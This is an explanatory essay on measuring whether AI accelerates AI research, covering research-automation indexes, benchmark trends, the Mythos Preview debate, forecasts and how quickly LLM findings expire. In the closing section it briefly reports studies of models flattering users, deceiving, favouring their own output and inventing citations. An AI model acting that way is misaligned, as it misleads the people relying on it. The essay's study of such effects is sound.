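In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

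Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or AL4, and none reached AL5.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this work as driven by Claude. That wording suggests more independence than AL4 requires, because a person still chooses the task and supervises it, and choosing the task is an important part of research.

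Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, which its own models rated. A model may overrate work by a similar model, and outsiders cannot check the ratings because the records are confidential. Embedded evaluators could rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings, then publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

The scale is also new. Epoch AI, which developed it, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and calls the list a first attempt that may misdescribe some tasks or leave some out. The percentage also depends on how much weight a company gives quick tasks compared with long ones.

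The share of tasks Claude leads can also rise without speeding up any existing work. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month without AI, then gives Claude 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 26% of the 135 tasks, but the original 100 take as long as before. Anthropic uses Claude for some work of this kind, such as long-postponed cleanup. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. These were probably "Cadillac tasks" in METR's sense, in which case the company did not save four years of work.

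### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have.

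Much of OpenAI's evidence measures how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human labour. This figure is based on running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too.

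OpenAI's success rates are more informative. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and the rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several levels of difficulty. However, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents complete 60 tasks, fail 20, and the outcomes of another 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

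Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so success on a task lasting a few days probably depends on human guidance even more often.

The claim is plausible if "intern" means a system that does defined tasks with supervision. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. OpenAI also expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its individual measures, because of other bottlenecks.

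### Research tasks with a fixed score

AI systems have done best on research tasks where a program can score each attempt. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

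This is good evidence of progress between the two models, since both started from the same code. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient that code was, and that the result doesn't mean real training runs became 52 times faster.

A more ambitious test concerned the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method closed. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 for computing and model use.

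The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings without human direction, so they did more than optimise existing code. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products. The two researchers spent only about 112 hours on the problem, assuming they worked eight-hour days. The agents clearly outperformed these two people on this task, but the fixed score made it easy to see which ideas to pursue.

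Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement, which has no such score. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It picked Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

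Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% result does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. On another 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time, which shows that it did not simply favour other Claude models. The increase from 51% to 64% is reasonable evidence of improvement, though the judge might give higher ratings to suggestions that sound like its own advice.

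### Letting the original authors judge

When research has no fixed score, some developers have tested it by submitting AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers which papers they were. One such paper passed review at a workshop in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and the reviews are unreliable. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and a second review would have rejected about half of those that the first had accepted.

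In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed a test they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. An agent worked on each question, and one of the original paper's authors reviewed the result. The agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

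One question was how far developers can control the personas language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data receives data unlike what it usually handles. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. They could search the web, delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for criticism.

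Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow. One reviewer objected that the agent concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. The team had to fix one bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the tests, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

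The agents' main problem was deciding what to do after a setback. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agent studying tables rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never went back to looking for a new one. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

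To check whether the harness had caused the failures, the team repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days without reserving enough for its most promising idea. It found a more realistic dataset than the Claude agent had used, but the team saw most of the same failures and no new contribution to the field.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The low scores and detailed records are more informative, because they show similar mistakes across different questions and models.

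The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The AI reviewers agreed about many of the faults, which makes bias a less likely explanation for the rejections. The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap. Few researchers could produce a NeurIPS paper in six days, so the test shows that the agents fell short of the conference's standard, but not that they did worse than people would have in the same time.

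The result also reflects only one point in time. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the two the team used. Repeating the test with new papers would show whether the agents' judgement has improved along with their engineering.

### Why a tenfold gain can shrink to twofold

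The agents' uneven abilities matter because a project includes work of many kinds. Suppose AI makes 60% of a research project ten times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged. If the original project took one unit of time, the new one takes:

0.4 + 0.6 / 10 = 0.46

The whole project becomes 1 / 0.46 ≈ 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 0.4 units, so the speedup could never exceed 2.5 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

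The unchanged work now takes up 87% of the project (0.4 / 0.46), up from 40%. That work may be choosing a question, reviewing code or waiting for a model to finish training. People at Anthropic, like those at the company that doubled its pull requests, cannot review code as fast as AI writes it.

The calculation assumes that the parts happen one after another and that the team does the same project as before. It leaves out that a team may find a better method if AI lets it test many more ideas at once. But those tests need computing power, which does not grow just because agents write code faster.

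### Has the overall pace changed?

Researchers can measure the overall pace of progress by tracking how quickly new models improve on benchmarks. METR (2026) points out that this measure lags, because faster research raises scores only once a company has built a better model. Researchers must also separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and greater computing power.

Anthropic reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Its staff could still be working several times faster on some tasks, because even a tenfold speedup would double the overall pace only if it applied to at least about 56% of the work. The finding also does not rule out a smaller overall gain, such as 50%, which would still matter.

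More recently, METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, staff and the scores of unreleased models. According to the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic's models were likely improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This would be compatible with Anthropic's earlier finding if greater computing power or human ideas caused much of the increase, or if progress on less well-defined work was slower. The tests described above also found AI systems strongest on well-specified tasks.

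### Would faster research keep getting faster?

Researchers also disagree about whether these gains will compound. The answer depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model takes 12 months to develop without AI, and each new generation of AI doubles the speed of 60% of the work. The following generations would take 8.4, 6.6 and 5.7 months, and the time could never fall below 4.8 months because the other 40% of the work would still take that long. If AI doubled the speed of all the work each time, they would take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and progress would soon become extremely fast unless something else, such as a shortage of computing power, held it back.

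Anthropic argues that AI can speed up most of the work in AI research because the field seldom advances through brilliant new ideas. In its view, researchers usually make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude now does this well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, each person could direct far more work than before. Anthropic also thinks models may eventually acquire research judgement, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

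The shadow evaluations are evidence for a slower path, since the agents failed at the judgement that Anthropic leaves to people. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a 2026 report on the economics of self-improvement by Cunningham and colleagues, who distinguish broad from narrow AI capabilities. If AI improves only at narrow tasks with clear scores, the work left to people may limit the gains, as in the example where the time never falls below 4.8 months. Cunningham and colleagues want more data on how AI compares with human researchers across the full range of research work.

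Neither side knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. If companies can make most of their progress by improving scores on well-defined measures, agents with poor judgement could still speed up that progress a great deal. Anthropic's record of code review suggests that removing one bottleneck tends to expose another, but it does not show how long each will last.

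The risk can grow without a runaway process. In the slower example, AI never takes over the last 40% of the work, but the time between models falls from 12 months to less than 6 within three generations. Safety researchers would then have less than half as long to study each model before the next one arrived.

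## Is an advance faster than the trend, and how well do such judgements last?

A record score may be ordinary progress, because AI scores have been rising for years. Suppose an index of ability rises by 14 points a year, and the best model scored 160 six months ago. The trend then predicts 167 today. A new model that scores 168 beats the old record by 8 points but the forecast by only 1.

To make this comparison fairly, researchers fit a line to the earlier models and extend it to the new model's release date. They leave the new model out of the fit, because it would pull the line towards itself. They can then express the difference as time:

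months ahead = 12 × (score − forecast) / (points gained per year)

The model in the example is less than a month ahead. Researchers also need to know how far earlier models were from the trend line. If those models were usually about 3 points above or below it, a gap of 1 point is no sign of a faster trend.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend over many years, because models soon score close to the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale:

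expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The slope, s, is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. With a slope of 0.2, chosen for illustration, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 145 and 12% on one of difficulty 160. Researchers can still compare two models tested on different benchmarks if enough other models were tested on both.

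The index becomes less certain when a model is too good for most of the tests. On a benchmark of difficulty 120 with the same slope, a model at 150 should score 99.8% and one at 155 should score 99.9%. A few faulty questions would hide that difference.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rate has stayed roughly steady. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, so Astra's record score was close to the trend.

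Any such index depends on which benchmarks its makers include, and a single score can hide uneven progress. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes an alternative proposal from OpenAI to track the pace of progress by publishing the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It changes smoothly and has no pass mark, but it would not reflect gains from later training or a better harness.

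### Doubling times depend on the starting date

METR's time horizons, which express the difficulty of tasks as human working time, have grown roughly exponentially, so METR describes the trend by how long the horizon takes to double. In its January 2026 update, METR gave three doubling times for three starting dates. The last column of the table uses each of them to predict the horizon of a model released on 7 April 2026, the date of Claude Mythos Preview. The prediction starts from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier:

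| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 8.6 hours |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 10.8 hours |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 15.2 hours |

METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. That is nearly twice the prediction from the longest window, which starts in 2019, but only slightly above the prediction from the shortest, which starts in 2024. Someone can therefore make the model look like a leap or routine progress by choosing where the trend starts.

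The starting estimate adds even more uncertainty. With the middle doubling time, predictions range from 5.8 to 24.7 hours across the 95% interval for Opus 4.5. METR also distrusts estimates above 16 hours, so we can't tell from these data whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

A trend fitted only to recent models is more relevant if the rate has changed, but it uses fewer models and is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, the doubling time since 2019 hardly moved, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. Both drops came from the new tasks rather than from any new model. The tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made the trend line steeper.

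*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the update, argues that the faster trend since 2024 is real because the ECI began rising faster at about the same time. This gives the claim some support, since the index covers more than software. But the two measures are not fully independent, because AI companies' focus on coding affects both.

Readers of the essay pointed out that the trend looks different when the horizon is measured at 80% success instead of 50%. One of them saw little progress after GPT-4, then a rapid rise as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. The 50% and 80% horizons had previously risen together, so the difference may reflect noise in the recent 50% estimates.

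The essay also predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's current tasks are too short to test this prediction well.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

Anthropic (2026) reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores when it introduced Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether this was the start of a faster trend.

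Anthropic had tested for such a change with its own version of the ECI, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report, explains that Anthropic split the trend at an earlier model, fitted a straight line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up. According to *Overview*, a summary in the same notes, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the split point.

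One unusual model can produce that whole range. Suppose scores rise by 1 point a month for a year, from 140 to 152. Two months later a new model scores 160, which is 6 points above the trend. If we split the trend at month 12, scores then rise by 8 points in 2 months, and the ratio is 4. If we split it at month 6, when the score was 146, they rise by 14 points in 8 months, and the ratio is 1.75. The later split gives a higher ratio because it spreads the same 6 extra points over less time.

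The distance from the old trend is easier to interpret. Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The line followed Anthropic's own models, so part of the gap could have come from catching up with competitors. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones because they use a different version of the index, which Anthropic clarified in a correction a day after publishing the report.

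Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks to look for a faster-than-trend advance. The benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

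Some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap. *How good is Mythos?* concluded that one set of cyber results could fit either a model exactly on trend or one several months ahead.

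The evidence of a leap in finding new vulnerabilities is less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to look for such vulnerabilities, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

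Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objected to drawing wider conclusions from METR's graph. He pointed out that the graph covers only software tasks and requires only 50% success, and that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on the broader ECI. He also suspected that much of the recent gain came from code interpreters and better harnesses. That would change the explanation for the advance, but customers who get the whole system would still benefit from it.

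A model can be 7 months ahead of the trend in writing attacks and closer to it overall, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither result shows that the trend has become faster. A company can get ahead of the trend once, for example by training an unusually large model, and then continue at the old rate. Showing a lasting change would require later models to keep moving further ahead of the old trend.

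Later evidence so far suggests no large change in the general rate of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the company's old trend, but this is weak evidence because it was a less capable model than Mythos Preview. The public ECI is more informative, and it was still rising at close to its previous rate five months after Mythos Preview.

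Even a clear break in the trend would not show what caused it. According to *Overview*, Anthropic attributed the faster progress to research by humans rather than by AI. Outsiders would need the company's internal records to check this.

### Predictions that can turn out wrong

After a result is known, a commentator can choose the benchmark, the starting date and the success rate that best support a conclusion. Suppose progress is steady and a commentator looks at ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a false break in the trend. The chance that at least one of them does is:

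1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the commentator names one measure before the release, the chance of wrongly finding a break from the trend stays at 5%. A result is therefore stronger evidence when the prediction or pass mark was fixed in advance than when it was chosen afterwards. Fixing it in advance also makes it harder for a sceptic to raise the standard once a model has met it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The group made many of its predictions specific enough to check. For example, it forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score that August was about 75%.

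In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantities it had forecast was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a development that the scenario expected to take 12 months would take about 18. Although the group graded itself, anyone can check the numerical grades because it had published the figures beforehand. The qualitative grades leave more room for generous judgement. Being roughly right about 2025 is also only weak evidence that the scenario's much more dramatic later events will happen.

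Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute again concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

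These errors concern benchmarks, and forecasts of AI's economic effects might be wrong in a different direction. Still, they are a reason not to treat the median expert's view as a cautious estimate that AI is unlikely to exceed. The AI Security Institute also predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its Zero Energy network, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so within the year. The institute had fixed the test beforehand, so nobody could claim that the task was chosen to make the model look good.

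A public bet adds a cost for being wrong. In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

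The stakes show how confident each side would have to be if only the money mattered. Brundage breaks even when:

probability of at least eight × $2,000 = probability of fewer than eight × $20,000

This holds at a probability of about 91%. The bet therefore sets a demanding standard for Brundage, who will lose if AI manages only seven tasks, even though it will have advanced a great deal. People may also disagree about what counts as Nobel-calibre, so a panel of judges has to decide.

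In his essay on METR's graph, Marcus predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, scored 15.8%. This supports the 20% limit but does not settle whether Mythos would have scored under 10%.

### How long do findings about AI stay true?

New models can also overturn published findings about what AI systems do badly. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios (*AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, 2026) that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". A better system may invalidate a result the week after it is published.

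The age of the tested model is not enough to show that a judgement no longer holds. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 records and measured how old the evidence was, but could not estimate how much age had changed the results. Researchers have to repeat the original tests on newer models to measure that change.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs) on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. The set included large and small models, both open-weight and closed. For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same test on the models and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date.

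They then divided the effect that the line gave for 30 September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A result of 1 means that the effect is as strong as it was, and 0 means that it has gone. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained:

| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, dropping correct answers when challenged |
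| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Trouble with questions that need two linked facts, social biases, invented software package names |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly findings about preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring a model's own output, praising what the user prefers, uneven "random" numbers |

One of the findings that no longer hold comes from a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. Of the works it cited, 55% did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented citations.

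A finding can expire while the problem persists. If the effect is the share of citations that are invented, the finding counts as expired at a fitted rate of 11%, a fifth of the original 55%. That rate would still be unacceptable in a literature review. A finding can also expire while some individual models still show a strong effect, because expiry depends on the trend line.

The results varied by subject. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, as had six of the eleven about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. Three of the ten about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or became stronger. These groups are too small for precise comparisons, but most of the expired findings were about failures that no longer occur in newer models.

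Most of the findings had disappeared or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, gives their average life as about 16 months. The finding that models overcomplicate simple arithmetic lasted about a month and a half, while their disproportionate tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

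The study is good evidence against general claims that "AI cannot do this" when they rest on one old model. It does not show that the original researchers were wrong, because GPT-3.5 did invent more than half of its citations in that test. It is a mistake, though, to repeat the finding without the model's name and the date. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with "generative AI" on written questions but had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The paper acknowledged this limitation.

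The 44% does not apply to all research on language models, because Queen and Zou selected well-known findings instead of a random sample. Researchers often cite a finding because its effect is striking, and striking effects tend to shrink when someone repeats the test. Developers are also most likely to fix the failures that attract attention.

Reusing the published prompts also risks contamination. A model that counts the letters in a famous example might still fail on an unfamiliar word.

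The dates when the findings stopped holding are also estimates. Some of the findings date from late 2022, but the oldest model in the study is from July 2024, so the tests could not show when an effect faded if it had disappeared before then. A trend line through models of very different sizes may also describe none of them well. An old weakness can matter long after the newest models have lost it, because people keep using older ones. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, pointed out that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

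Queen and Zou published their study online on 2 November 2026 without peer review. Turner thinks waiting several months would probably have made the results stale, and he advises other researchers to post their work before review or even skip review. Early publication makes sense for findings that become outdated this quickly. Skipping review is riskier, because reviewers can catch a bad trend line or an unfair test, and a new model's release does not fix either fault.
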